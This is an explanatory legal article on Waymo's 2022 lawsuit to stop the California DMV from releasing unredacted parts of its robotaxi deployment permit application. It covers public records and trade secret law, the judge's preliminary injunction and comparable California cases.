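# Waymo's 2022 lawsuit against the California DMV over redacted safety records

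## What Waymo filed with the DMV, and why the public could ask for it

In January 2022 the robotaxi company Waymo sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to stop it from releasing an unredacted copy of Waymo's successful application to run self-driving cars commercially in and around San Francisco. Someone the judge did not name in her ruling had requested the application under the state's public records law. On 22 February 2022, in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles*, Judge Shelleyanne Chang of Sacramento County Superior Court granted Waymo a preliminary injunction to keep the redacted passages secret until the court decided the case. Neither the DMV nor the requester opposed the injunction.

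Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Jin and Dave (2021), in *Waymo, Cruise seek permits to charge for autonomous car rides*, reported for Reuters that Waymo had sold rides in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2019 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. Under a 2012 state law, California's DMV writes the rules for self-driving cars and decides which companies may use them on public roads.

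### Testing permits and deployment permits

A testing permit allows a company to test its cars on public roads, but its own employees or contractors must be in charge of them. The DMV issues one permit for cars with a trained test driver in the seat and another for cars with no driver inside, which the company must monitor remotely. Waymo had held the first since 2014 and the second since October 2018. A company may give members of the public rides during testing, but it may not charge them.

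A deployment permit lifts that limit by allowing a company to offer its cars to the public outside a testing program, whether by selling them, leasing them or charging to carry people and goods in them. The DMV grants these permits both for cars that need a driver and for cars that do not. A company that wants to carry paying passengers must also get a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

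The application matters long after the DMV approves it. A deployment permit, unlike a two-year testing permit, has no end date, and the application limits what the company may do under it. The company must file an amended application before it drives in a new area or on a new type of road, or raises its vehicles' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The DMV can suspend the permit immediately if the company deploys functions it didn't disclose in the application or has misrepresented safety information.

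### What an applicant had to hand over

In 2021 the requirements stood in section 228.06 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations. The version in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a document that contains the deployment rules as well, took effect on 16 April 2021, after Waymo had filed and before it got its permit. The application form that goes with it dates from July 2020, so the form at least was probably the one Waymo filled in. (The DMV rewrote the section in 2026 and renumbered it 228.08; the old wording survives, struck through, in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.)

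An applicant first described the operational design domain, meaning the area, road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. It had to certify that the cars could not drive themselves outside that domain. It also had to list the common conditions the system could not handle, or explain how the system would safely disengage when it encountered them. The DMV's examples include snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones.

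The applicant then had to describe how it had designed the car to react if it ended up in such conditions anyway, for example if a car permitted to drive in light fog met a thick bank of it. The car might hand control to the driver, pull out of the travel lanes, or keep going until it reached somewhere it could stop. It might also enter what the DMV calls a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state that a car falls back on when its system fails or a driver ignores a request to take over. The applicant had to describe breakdowns of the technology separately, including how the car would come safely to a complete stop when a failure endangered its occupants or anyone else on the road.

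The applicant also had to submit a summary of its testing, which listed every place where it had tested the vehicle, the total miles driven in autonomous mode on public and private roads, and the methods used to validate the car's performance. The summary also gave the number of collisions on public roads in which the self-driving car had injured or killed someone or done more than $1,000 of damage to any one person's property. For each collision, the applicant had to explain the cause in full and describe what it had done about it.

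Much of the rest consisted of certifications. The company certified, among other things, that:

- a recorder on each car stores at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision;
- the cars meet federal safety standards or have an exemption from them;
- the system obeys traffic law, except where breaking it makes people safer;
- the cars meet current industry standards for defense against cyberattacks;
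- the company has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for California's roads.

For cars that need no driver, Waymo had to certify more, including that there was a communication link to any remote operator. Along with its certifications, it had to submit proof of insurance or a bond, a privacy notice, a fee of $3,275 and a plan for police and firefighters. The plan explained how to reach a remote operator, tell whether the car is driving itself and get it off the road. Waymo also had to send a copy of any assessment it had published of its approach to safety. Someone had to sign each plan or report under penalty of perjury.

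These items differ a good deal in how much they reveal. A reader learns from a certification on cyberattacks that the company vouches for its defenses, but not how they work. The descriptions reveal more, and an honest account of how a car reacts outside its domain, or of why a collision happened, is useful to a safety researcher and could be useful to a competitor for much the same reasons. Waymo later fought over passages of this sort. According to *Waymo sues California DMV over sensitive self-driving safety information* (2022), they included details of how its cars might respond in emergencies and outside their intended area.

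Section 228.06 set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. The DMV had to approve an application once the company had submitted everything on the list and had done enough testing "to satisfy the department" that the cars were safe. The DMV based that judgment heavily on what the company had written, and it could ask for more information. It sent Waymo follow-up questions, which Waymo answered. According to Government Technology, the file that the requester wanted consisted of the completed form, the attachments, and those answers.

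Waymo's earlier application for a permit to test cars without drivers, which is not the one in dispute, gives some idea of what such a filing contains. It included Waymo's published safety report and week-by-week training outlines for its "fleet response specialists", with classroom sessions, supervised practice and a final assessment.

### When Waymo applied and when it got the permit

Waymo applied on 19 January 2021, according to state documents that Jin and Dave reviewed for their report that May. It proposed to keep a safety driver behind the wheel of its Chrysler Pacifica minivans and Jaguar I-Pace SUVs. The vehicles would run around the clock in San Francisco and northern San Mateo County, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. Waymo said it might switch off autonomous mode on freeway ramps, in construction zones, and in heavy rain or on wet roads. It reported just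 over 83,000 autonomous miles in the proposed area. Its rival Cruise, which applied in March, reported 2 million in San Francisco.

An outline of Waymo's operational design domain was published about eight months before the company sued. That does little to weaken its later claim, because the fact that a car may leave autonomous mode on a freeway ramp reveals little about how it does so.

The California DMV (2021) issued Waymo's permit and announced it on 30 September 2021, a little over eight months after Waymo applied. Press accounts give different dates. *Waymo sues California DMV over sensitive self-driving safety information* puts the permit in January 2021, and The Robot Report puts it in October 2021. The January date cannot be right, since Jin and Dave found the DMV still reviewing the application in May; most likely someone confused the month of the application with the month of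 the permit. The permit allowed Waymo to offer commercial services in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog. Cruise got its permit the same day, and only the delivery startup Nuro had received one before them.

Waymo still could not charge passengers when Judge Chang ruled. The CPUC (2022) issued the second permit six days later, on 28 February 2022, but it covered only rides with a safety driver present. Paid driverless rides needed further approvals, although press reports at the time described the application as "driverless". The DMV amended Waymo's permit to allow these rides in November 2022 (Hope, 2022, *Waymo robotaxis open to public in Phoenix, granted San Francisco license*), and the CPUC approved them on 10 August 2023 in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023).

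### Why a company's application is a public record

Waymo's application is a public record, even though Waymo wrote it and most of it concerns Waymo's own technology. The California Public Records Act (CPRA) defines a public record broadly, as any writing about "the conduct of the public's business" that a state or local agency has prepared, owned, used or retained. The DMV used the application to decide whether Waymo's cars could go on public roads, and kept it afterward.

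Under the act, every person has a right to inspect any public record unless an exemption applies. The state constitution contains a similar right, which City of Seal Beach's *Compliance with the Public Records Act* quotes at the start. The requester's purpose does not matter, so an agency must treat a competitor's request as it would a journalist's. To withhold a record, the agency must show either that a specific exemption covers it or that, on the facts, the public interest in withholding it clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it. *Waymo Presses Ahead On Driverless Testing* (Noack, 2018) describes an earlier request under the act, in which a local newspaper, the Mountain View Voice, obtained the company's driverless testing permit in 2018.

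An exemption rarely covers a whole document. If an agency can reasonably separate the exempt part from the rest, it must delete that part and release what remains. For example, if one paragraph on a ten-page form contains protected information, the requester should get all ten pages with that paragraph blacked out. This is why the dispute over Waymo's application was about redactions, not whether the DMV would release the document at all.

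The exemption at issue lets an agency withhold a record if federal or state law exempts it from disclosure or prohibits its release. The legislature expressly counted the privilege rules in the state's Evidence Code among those laws, and Waymo relied on the privilege for owners of trade secrets.

California's public records law also bars an agency from letting an outside party control the release of information that the public is entitled to see, so the DMV could not leave the decision to Waymo. Under the same law, an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally waives the exemption, which makes a release very hard to take back.

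Judge Chang cited the act's old section numbers, which changed when a reorganization took effect on 1 January 2023. The California Legislature declared in its *California Public Records Act* (2021) that the reorganization was not meant to change the act's substance. The table matches the old numbers to the new ones, following the California Law Revision Commission's *Disposition of Former Law* (2019).

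| Rule | Government Code section in 2022 | Section since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access as a fundamental right | 6250 | 7921.000 |
| Definition of a public record | 6252(e) | 7920.530 |
| Right to inspect; release of separable parts | 6253(a) | 7922.525 |
| No control by outside parties | 6253.3 | 7921.005 |
| Exemption for records that other laws protect | 6254(k) | 7927.705 |
| Waiver through release | 6254.5 | 7921.505 |
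| Agency must justify withholding | 6255(a) | 7922.000 |
| Purpose of the request irrelevant | 6257.5 | 7921.300 |

### What counts as a trade secret

California Civil Code section 3426.1 defines a trade secret as information, such as a formula, method, process or computer program, that meets two conditions. It must have actual or potential economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to people who could profit from it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

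A bakery's recipe qualifies as a trade secret if rivals would pay to have it and the owner keeps it in a safe and shows it only to two bakers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Printing the recipe on the bag would disqualify it. The use of rye was never a secret, because any customer can taste it.

A robotaxi company's filing contains both kinds of information. Anyone on the sidewalk can watch a Waymo car pull over in fog, but they can't see which sensor reading made it do so or what instructions the company's staff follow afterwards. Each sentence in the application has to be judged separately, which is hard for a reader who has only the redacted version.

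On the second condition, Kennedy, writing for a University of Richmond law journal, lists the precautions Waymo described in its complaint: it limited which employees could see the information, put software and physical barriers around it, and required confidentiality agreements. Waymo had also marked what it sent to the DMV "Confidential Business Information". That label is some evidence that Waymo tried to keep the material secret, but it doesn't create an exemption, so the DMV still needed a legal ground for each passage it withheld.

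## How the redactions were made, challenged and taken to court

### Waymo's first redactions

The DMV told Waymo about the request on 18 October 2021, less than three weeks after it issued the permit. The requester wanted the application and, according to The Next Web's *Court allows Waymo to keep ‘incident’ data under wraps* (2022), Waymo's emails with the DMV. The DMV asked Waymo for redacted copies. Waymo blacked out what it regarded as trade secrets, and the DMV sent that version to the requester. Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, a syndicated Los Angeles Times article, reports that major portions were blacked out, including some of the DMV's own questions.

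Waymo had good reason to redact too much, because an unnecessary redaction did it no harm at this stage, while a secret, once released, could not be made secret again. DMV staff could have checked the redactions, since they had the full text and had read it closely enough to send follow-up questions. But neither the ruling nor the press coverage indicates that the department rejected any of them. The requester had only the redacted copy and so could not tell which redactions were justified.

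The oddest redactions are those covering the DMV's own questions. A question can reveal part of its answer. In a hypothetical example, an official who asked why the car ignores one of its sensors on steep hills would reveal that it does. Waymo may therefore have had a case for hiding a few of the questions, but the DMV had written them and hardly needed Waymo's help to see what they revealed.

### The DMV's usual practice

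The DMV had handled an earlier Waymo filing in much the same way. In 2018 The Recorder, a legal newspaper, requested Waymo's application to test cars without drivers. Miller (2018) reported in *Waymo’s Driverless Application Is Scrubbed of Insurance Details* that the DMV had removed the insurers' names and the amounts the policies would pay. A DMV spokesman could not immediately explain why. Emily Bisnett, a DMV lawyer, said the agency was not releasing information that Waymo had identified as trade secrets.

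The state required $5 million in insurance or a bond, and evidence of insurance is the first attachment in Waymo's *Application Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog obtained the same redacted file and objected that it did not show whether the $5 million covered each of the 39 cars in each accident or was the total for all accidents the fleet caused. The difference matters to anyone the cars might hit, and it is hard to see what a rival would gain from knowing it.

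The practice continued after the lawsuit. In December 2022 Ben Welsh asked the DMV, through the records-request site MuckRock, for every testing application it had rejected. The correspondence is public as *Rejected autonomous vehicle test permit applications* (Welsh, 2022). Bisnett replied in February 2023 with a file from Pony.ai, another self-driving car company. She wrote that Pony.ai had "asserted" that its insurance information was a trade secret or otherwise confidential, so the DMV had redacted it. Pony.ai had also redacted phone numbers itself. Bisnett cited no exemption and did not give the DMV's own assessment of the company's claim.

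Three files from two companies are a small sample, and the DMV's lawyers may have reviewed the redactions without mentioning it. An agency can reasonably ask a company what it considers secret, because the company knows best what its rivals don't know. But an agency that adopts the company's answer unchecked comes close to letting the company control the release, which state law forbids.

### The challenge and the lawsuit

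On 3 January 2022 the DMV told Waymo that the requester had challenged some of the redactions. On 20 January Waymo agreed to withdraw some of them, which suggests it had blacked out more than it needed to. The concession may also have been tactical, since a shorter list of redactions is easier to defend in court.

The DMV told Waymo that it would have to release everything unredacted unless a court stopped it. Accounts differ on when it gave this warning. The Trucker's *Waymo sues to keep data on AV emergencies secret* dates it to 3 January. The Sacramento County Superior Court gave no date but mentioned the warning after describing the concession of 20 January, and O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) places it after "some additional back and forth". The DMV probably gave at least a first warning early in the month, because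 Waymo sued on 21 January and is unlikely to have prepared the case in a day.

The DMV first withheld the passages Waymo had marked, then proposed to release all of them, although the public records act called for a judgment on each one. Government Technology observed that the DMV was in effect leaving that judgment to the court.

According to Waymo's complaint, the DMV invited the company to sue. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022) adds that, by Waymo's account, the DMV advised it to seek a temporary restraining order (a short-term court order that keeps matters as they are until a hearing) against the department. Glickman (2023), in a critical article for The American Prospect, treats the invitation as one of several signs that the industry had captured its regulator. A more mundane explanation is that a court order would protect the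 DMV from both sides. The requester could have sued if the DMV had defended the redactions, and Waymo would have had a grievance if the DMV had released the file. When Glickman asked for comment, the DMV replied only that companies have the right to ask a court to prevent a release.

Waymo sued 95 days after it first heard of the request and asked for a temporary and a permanent injunction. Lawyers call this a reverse-CPRA action because usually the person who wants the records is the one who sues. The defendants were the DMV and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties Waymo could not yet identify. According to Daily Journal's *Waymo fights DMV release of trade secrets* (2022), the complaint did not identify the requester, and it was probably not Consumer Watchdog. Glickman describes the requester as an individual citizen, but reports from the time leave open whether it was a person or an organization.

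The suit made it harder and financially riskier for the requester to object to the redactions. Before that, the requester probably had to do little more than write to the DMV. To oppose Waymo in court, the requester would have had to join a case that named only the DMV as a defendant, probably give up anonymity, and argue about passages only the other side had read. Glickman writes that requesters in such cases also risk owing the winner's legal fees, and cannot automatically recover their own if they win. David Loy, legal director of the First Amendment Coalition, told Glickman that this makes it easy for rich companies to drive requesters out of court. Waymo, which Glickman says was worth $30 billion, could easily afford a lawsuit.

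### What Waymo blacked out

According to Government Technology, Waymo wanted to keep these subjects secret:

- how it plans to handle emergencies;
- what it would do if a car started driving somewhere it was not supposed to go;
- the limits on the car's ability to manage San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills;
- descriptions of crashes.

The Trucker and The Next Web, which both summarize the complaint, add:

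- how and when the car hands control to a trained driver;
- how Waymo assesses disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving or a human takes over;
- how Waymo assesses collisions.

The emergencies included failures of the automated driving system and situations where local rules require the car to stop, according to Hawkins in *Waymo wins bid to keep some of its robotaxi safety details secret*. Waymo also wanted to withhold how a car "identifies and navigates through certain conditions", according to the court filing quoted in *Waymo sues California DMV over sensitive self-driving safety information*.

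Glickman's examples of the redacted material sound trivial, such as how a car comes to a safe stop "in light of local curb conditions and regulations". But the injunction was still in force when Glickman wrote, so that phrase is more likely a description of a redaction from Waymo's own court papers than the hidden text itself. The redacted passage may not be trivial, so the phrase does little to weaken Waymo's claim.

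### Crash descriptions and crash analysis

Many reports presented the case as a fight over crashes. Hawkins's article was titled *Waymo sues California DMV to keep driverless crash data under wraps*, SFist wrote of a legal battle over crash data, and Gizmodo referred to records of test car crashes. The term "crash data" blurs the difference between descriptions of crashes and analyses of them. Suppose a Waymo car brakes for a cyclist and a van hits it from behind. A description of the crash gives the time, place, speeds and damage. An analysis covers whether the car braked later than it should have, which part of the software was responsible and what the engineers changed afterward.

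The complaint itself is good evidence that Waymo withheld analysis of collisions. In it, Waymo claimed secrecy for its internal processes for "assessing and, if necessary, remediating" the circumstances behind certain collisions, and argued that its assessments of those collisions could give competitors "strategic insight". The claim that Waymo withheld descriptions of collisions rests mainly on one sentence in Government Technology, which quotes nothing from the complaint to support it. In her ruling, Judge Chang referred only to "business processes" that draw on what Waymo had learned from experience, and did not mention collisions.

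That sentence may still be partly right. The explanations of collisions that the application rules required probably mix description with analysis, so if Waymo blacked out a whole explanation, it removed both. But in the passages that journalists quoted from the complaint, Waymo does not claim that the number of collisions, or when and where they happened, is secret. As Miller noted in 2018, companies with testing permits had to report collisions publicly anyway.

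### Waymo's arguments and the replies to them

Waymo told the press that every self-driving car company has "an obligation to demonstrate the safety of its technology". Its spokesman, Nicholas Smith, said the company had "transparently and consistently" shared safety data and would keep working with the DMV to decide "what is appropriate for us to share publicly". That wording suggests that Waymo had a say in whether its application was released, although the application was a public record. The DMV declined to comment on the suit.

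Waymo argued in its complaint, as quoted by Kennedy, that disclosure would give rivals "unique insight" into its approach to important engineering and business problems. Samrat Kansara, a group product manager at Waymo, told the court that competitors would get the benefit of years of research "immediately, and for free". This is plausible for a method of tracing the causes of collisions, which a company may need years of driving to develop, but less so for the car's limits on hills and curves, since a rival could learn a good deal about those by following Waymo's cars around San Francisco. CleanTechnica reported that Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former general counsel of the self-driving startup nuTonomy, thought some of the information could be valuable to competitors but doubted that all of it was a trade secret.

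Waymo also argued that it had already made almost all of the application's information public, according to Engadget's *Waymo sues to keep autonomous vehicle emergency protocols secret*. It said the redactions covered technical details of how it achieved its safety performance. The claim that almost everything was already public is hard to reconcile with a package that had major portions blacked out, unless Waymo meant that it had published less detailed information on the same topics.

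Glickman objects that the hidden descriptions only show that Waymo complies with the law, much as a learner shows an examiner that they can stop at a stop sign. But the examiner only has to see the car stop, while the DMV had asked Waymo to explain how its cars would comply. A company's method of obeying a public rule can be a trade secret.

Waymo pointed to its internal precautions and the confidentiality markings on its filings as evidence that it had kept the information secret. Glickman replies that material so sensitive should perhaps not have gone to a public agency. But Waymo could not have obtained the permit without handing it over, and giving a regulator information that the law requires is different from publishing it.

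*Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures*, a February 2026 article from the law firm Fenwick, mentions the option of letting companies leave confidential information out of their applications. That would prevent most disputes like this one, but the DMV would then approve cars knowing less about how they behave when something goes wrong. The article also suggests that regulators run their own tests, which might supply some of the missing information.

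Waymo's broadest argument was that disclosure would have "a chilling effect across the industry". It said companies would hesitate to invest in self-driving cars for California if there were "a demonstrated track record of their trade secrets being released". Gizmodo countered that public doubts about safety could hold back investment too. It cited an August 2021 Morning Consult poll in which 47% of US adults thought self-driving cars were less safe than ordinary ones and 22% thought they were safer. The poll, as Gizmodo reports it, does not show whether more disclosure would have changed anyone's mind.

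A bigger weakness of the chilling-effect argument is that the known examples of DMV practice count against it. In 2018 the agency had withheld even insurance details because Waymo called them trade secrets, and releasing one application would hardly have established a pattern of disclosure. The permit rules do give the argument some force, because a company that must file the information can be sure of keeping it secret only by staying out of California. But Waymo applied with no guarantee that the information it marked confidential would stay secret.

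## What the judge decided and what was left open

### From restraining order to injunction

On 31 January 2022, ten days after it sued, Waymo asked Judge Chang at a short-notice hearing for a temporary restraining order. She granted it and ordered the DMV to show why she should not replace it with a preliminary injunction. The DMV had told Waymo in January that it would release the whole application unless a court stopped it, but on 14 February it filed a "Notice of Non-Opposition", stating that it did not oppose the injunction. This did not amount to conceding that the redacted passages were trade secrets.

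The circulating text of the decision is a tentative ruling, which a California judge can issue before a hearing to tell the parties what to expect. According to the Sacramento County Superior Court, it would become final unless a party asked the clerk to be heard by 4 p.m. on the court day before the hearing. Probably nobody did, since the DMV did not object and no one else had joined the case. Chang told Waymo's lawyers to draft the formal order, attach the ruling as an exhibit, and have the DMV's lawyers approve its form before she signed it. Waymo confirmed that week that she had granted the injunction.

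### Why Waymo could sue at all

The public records act lets a requester sue an agency that withholds records, but it has no procedure for someone who wants to stop an agency from releasing them. The California Court of Appeal created one in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012). Michael Chwe, a parent, had asked a school district for records of an investigation of a teacher whom the district had reprimanded for violating its sexual harassment policy. The district agreed to release the records, and the teacher sued to block the release.

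Chwe argued that the law did not allow this kind of lawsuit. In *Filarsky v. Superior Court* (2002), the California Supreme Court had barred agencies from suing to find out whether they must release a record, because requesters would then have to defend lawsuits they had not started. The Court of Appeal thought the teacher's position was different because he wanted a judge to review a decision the district had already made, and he had no other way to get that review. The judges admitted that the question was "not free from doubt".

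They also set a condition that matters for Waymo, which is that someone who sues to block a release must show that another law forbids it. The exemptions in the public records act are not enough, because they allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. The teacher relied on his constitutional right to privacy and lost, because the public's interest in how the district handled harassment outweighed his privacy.

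The court added that the requester should normally be a party to the case or at least be allowed to join. Waymo may not have known whom to name, but the DMV had been dealing with the requester for months.

Chwe also feared that an agency and a friendly plaintiff could cooperate to get around *Filarsky*. The Court of Appeal replied that the plaintiff would still have to prove the law forbade the release. It also expected the agency to defend its decision, so a requester could stay out of court at no cost. Neither safeguard had much effect in Waymo's case, because the DMV did not defend its decision and nobody was there to hold Waymo to its burden of proof.

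### The likelihood that Waymo would win

Chang applied the usual test for a preliminary injunction, which considers how likely Waymo was to win the case and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime with or without the injunction. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Waymo had the burden on both. Because it wanted to restrain a state agency in the performance of its duties, it also had to make a "significant showing of irreparable injury".

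To argue that it was likely to win, Waymo relied on section 1060 of the Evidence Code. That section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025), lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it and "prevent another from disclosing it". The privilege does not apply if it would tend to "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

Chang dealt with the trade-secret question in one sentence, writing that Waymo had provided "detailed declarations as to why the subject redactions are necessary". Taken literally, this is a finding about what Waymo filed. She did not cite the Civil Code's definition of a trade secret, discuss any individual passage, or mention having read the unredacted text. In the next sentence she wrote that there was "no evidence before the Court" of fraud or injustice, which was almost inevitable because no one had filed anything against Waymo.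 From these two points she concluded that Waymo's likelihood of winning was "very high".

Press reports often failed to distinguish the judge's findings from her summaries of Waymo's arguments, which she usually introduced with "Petitioner maintains" (Waymo was the petitioner).

| Statement in the ruling | Status |
|---|---|
| The material concerns Waymo's unique methods of driving and how its cars interact with support staff | Waymo's position |
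| Other material concerns business processes built on years of experience and not known outside Waymo | Waymo's position |
| Waymo provided detailed declarations supporting the redactions | Finding |
| There is no evidence that secrecy would conceal fraud or work injustice | Finding about the evidence filed |
| Waymo's likelihood of winning is very high | Finding |
| No one has shown that an injunction would harm the DMV or the requester in the meantime | Finding about the evidence filed |
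| Waymo would suffer great harm in the meantime without an injunction | Finding |
| Release would give competitors confidential information about the design and operation of Waymo's cars | Waymo's position |

In her account of the background, Chang wrote without attribution that Waymo had been required to produce "sensitive trade secret information". She was probably following Waymo's papers rather than making a finding. She also estimated how likely Waymo was to prove that the information was a trade secret, which she would have had no reason to do if she had already decided the point.

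### Harm to each side

Chang found no sign that the injunction would hurt the DMV or the requester, and noted that the court "has not been informed of any urgency". She found that the harm to Waymo from a release would be "great", citing only Waymo's own statement about its competitors. That is thin reasoning for an order restraining a state agency, but the conclusion is easy to defend because the court could correct a mistaken delay later but could not undo a release.

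Jim Ewert, legal counsel for the California News Publishers Association, points out in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *How reverse-CPRA lawsuits harm the public's right to know* that information can go "stale" while a case drags on. Nobody made that argument to Chang, who concluded that the balance "weighs heavily" in Waymo's favor.

### What happened when an agency fought back

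An earlier case about drug prices began much like Waymo's but ended differently. California requires drug companies to give 60 days' notice of large price increases to public and private buyers who register for it. In November 2018, Amgen emailed such a notice, marked "Confidential", to about 170 registered recipients, including the state's prison health agency. When Reuters asked the agency for the notices it had received, the agency told Amgen it would release them unless a court ordered otherwise. Amgen sued, claiming the same privilege that Waymo later claimed.

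The prison health agency, represented by the state attorney general, opposed the preliminary injunction. The trial court ruled against it, but the California Court of Appeal reversed in *Amgen Inc. v. The California Correctional Health Care Services* (2020). The appeal judges held that Amgen had not shown its planned prices were still secret after it sent notice of them to so many buyers. None of the buyers had a duty to keep the prices secret, and they could use the information to bargain with Amgen or find cheaper drugs. The trial judge had relied on a lack of evidence that anyone had passed the notice on, which put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Even at this early stage, Amgen had to produce some evidence of continued secrecy. Its claim of harm failed for the same reason.

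Waymo's facts were better than Amgen's. As far as anyone has reported, Waymo gave the redacted passages only to the DMV, which neither competes with it nor buys from it. An opponent could still have questioned whether the DMV was obliged to keep the passages secret, since the appeal judges held that Amgen's "Confidential" label did not bind the prison health agency.

Chang's remark that there was "no evidence" of fraud or injustice resembles the reasoning that the Court of Appeal rejected in Amgen's case, but the missing evidence there was different. Amgen lacked evidence that its information was secret, and secrecy is part of what makes something a trade secret. The appeal judges wrote that whoever claims the privilege must prove a right to it. They did not say whether that includes proving that secrecy would cause no injustice.

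The judges also raised a bigger threat to Waymo's case, which was that a company might not be able to use section 1060 of the Evidence Code to stop an agency that wanted to release a record. They left the question undecided but said it was "not a foregone conclusion" that a company could. Privileges in the Evidence Code normally apply in proceedings where the law can compel someone to testify, and answering a records request is not such a proceeding. The public records act turns these privileges into exemptions, but an exemption only permits an agency to withhold a record. If a company can't use section 1060 this way, Waymo's suit fails even if every redacted word is a trade secret.

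There are arguments on the other side. Section 1060 lets the owner prevent "another" from disclosing the secret, and it makes no exception for agencies. The trial judge in *Amgen* also worried that without such suits, a company's trade secrets would be at the agency's discretion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the California Supreme Court to take up the question. The court declined to review the case on 26 August 2020, according to the Chamber's *Amgen Inc. v. California Correctional Health Care Services* (2020). The question was still open eighteen months later, when Chang rated Waymo's chances "very high". She did not mention the question, and her rating is hard to reconcile with its being unresolved.

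### If the requester had appeared

An earlier case in the same Sacramento court gives some idea of what an opponent could have achieved. In 2015 the Sacramento News and Review asked the city for emails connected with Mayor Kevin Johnson's office. Some were exchanges with a law firm that represented Johnson and the National Conference of Black Mayors. The city said it would have to release the emails unless a court ordered otherwise, and Johnson and the conference sued. Like the DMV, the city did not oppose the suit, but the plaintiffs had also named the newspaper as a party, and it opposed them.

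The 2018 appeal decision, published by Justia as *Nat'l Conference of Black Mayors v. Chico Community Publishing, Inc*, describes what followed. Once the law firm had read the emails, it gave up its claim to several hundred and listed 158 as privileged. It then agreed to release 13 more, and the newspaper dropped its challenge to 32. The judge read the remaining 113 in private. He ordered the city to release 58 in full and 17 with redactions, and let it withhold 38. The claim shrank each time someone examined it closely, but the case concerned attorney-client privilege, so the proportions don't indicate how many of Waymo's redactions would have survived.

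The newspaper won but had to pay its own legal fees. The appeal court held that the public records act awards fees to requesters who sue an agency, not to those who defend a release against someone else's suit. According to the law firm F3 Law, another 2018 decision, involving the Pasadena police union, established that people who sue to block a release may have to pay the requester's fees. Recovering fees this way is uncertain, however, and the trial judge in the Sacramento case had also refused the newspaper's request on other grounds.

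Chang's finding about injustice would have been the easiest to challenge if the person who requested the records had appeared with evidence of a safety need. That evidence might have included videos of Waymo cars stopping in a San Francisco tunnel and a safety engineer's statement that no outsider could judge the risk without the redacted limits. Chang would then have had to weigh it against Waymo's evidence. Waymo could reasonably have replied that the DMV, the regulator responsible for safety, had read the full application, and the requester would have needed to show why that wasn't enough.

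The finding that there was no urgency would have been easier to overturn. The CPUC was about to decide whether Waymo could charge passengers, so anyone who wanted to use the records to influence that decision had a deadline. The finding that a release would harm Waymo would probably have held for any passage that Waymo could plausibly claim was secret.

Testing each redaction separately would have changed the decision the most. Chang estimated Waymo's chances once, for all the passages together, although Waymo had withdrawn some redactions only a month earlier. An older appeal decision, *Uribe v. Howie* (1971), suggests how she might have sorted them. According to the First Amendment Coalition's *Is a Salary/Wage Review Really A "Trade Secret"?* (2010), the judges held that pesticide spray reports filed with a regulator were not trade secrets. They distinguished information about single events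 from a process that a business uses continuously, and they considered the reports' value to the public.

Under that approach, Waymo's method of investigating collisions looks like a trade secret, but the facts of an individual collision do not. The current definition of a trade secret does not mention continuous use, so *Uribe* would not have settled the matter. Still, it seems most likely that a contested hearing would have led to an injunction covering only some of the redactions, unless the judge had decided that section 1060 could not support the suit at all.

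### How the press and lawyers read the ruling

Several reports treated the injunction as the end of the case. Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* described it as the end of a "short, bitter legal battle", and Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* reported that Waymo had won. In its statement, which both articles quote, Waymo correctly called the order a preliminary injunction. Two weeks before the ruling, Kennedy had identified the question in the lawsuit as whether trade-secret law protects this information. Chang only estimated how the court would eventually answer it. Gizmodo also attributed to her Waymo's warning about what competitors would learn.

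The ruling did not legally entitle other self-driving car companies to keep safety details secret, although the same article claimed it gave them "a green light" to do so. A trial court's order does not bind other courts, and according to the appellate law firm GMSR, lawyers in California may not cite one even as persuasive authority. Another company would have to bring its own suit with its own evidence, and the DMV could oppose it.

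The law firm O'Hagan Meyer presented the case as evidence that companies can prevent the "premature disclosure" of sensitive information they give to state agencies. Companies can still do what Waymo did by marking the filing confidential, proposing redactions, and going to court promptly with detailed declarations if the agency plans to release the redacted material. The firm was more careful than most reporters about what the injunction meant, and acknowledged that a court might later find that the information was not a trade secret. But its summary omits the DMV's decision not to oppose the injunction. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) suggested that the requester's failure to intervene was also a key factor. A company that takes the same steps may do no better than Amgen if the agency opposes the injunction.

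The Next Web asked in its headline what Waymo was hiding, and Gizmodo thought the redacted passages sounded like "dirty laundry". The ruling neither supports these suspicions nor clears Waymo of them, because Chang found only that no one had given her evidence of fraud. TechCrunch, which Engadget cites, raised a more careful objection that it was unclear whether everything Waymo had blacked out was a trade secret, or whether some of it would answer the public's concerns about safety.

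### What happened to the case afterward

It is unclear whether or how the case ended. Searches for the case number and the parties' names turn up no final judgment, settlement or dismissal, and Fenwick's February 2026 article mentions only the injunction. The court's docket would show whether the case is still open. No published account names the requester.

A long period without activity in the case would not be surprising. The appeal judges in *Amgen* observed that a company has little reason to continue a suit once a preliminary injunction has given it what it needs. Amgen dropped its suit after its price increases took effect. Waymo's need for secrecy has no similar end date, but while the injunction lasts, Waymo has little to gain from a final ruling and could lose. The DMV had shown no interest in contesting the suit, and the requester had never joined the case.

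If the suit has ended without a permanent injunction, the February 2022 order no longer restrains the DMV. Anyone could then request the application, and the DMV would have to decide again what to release.

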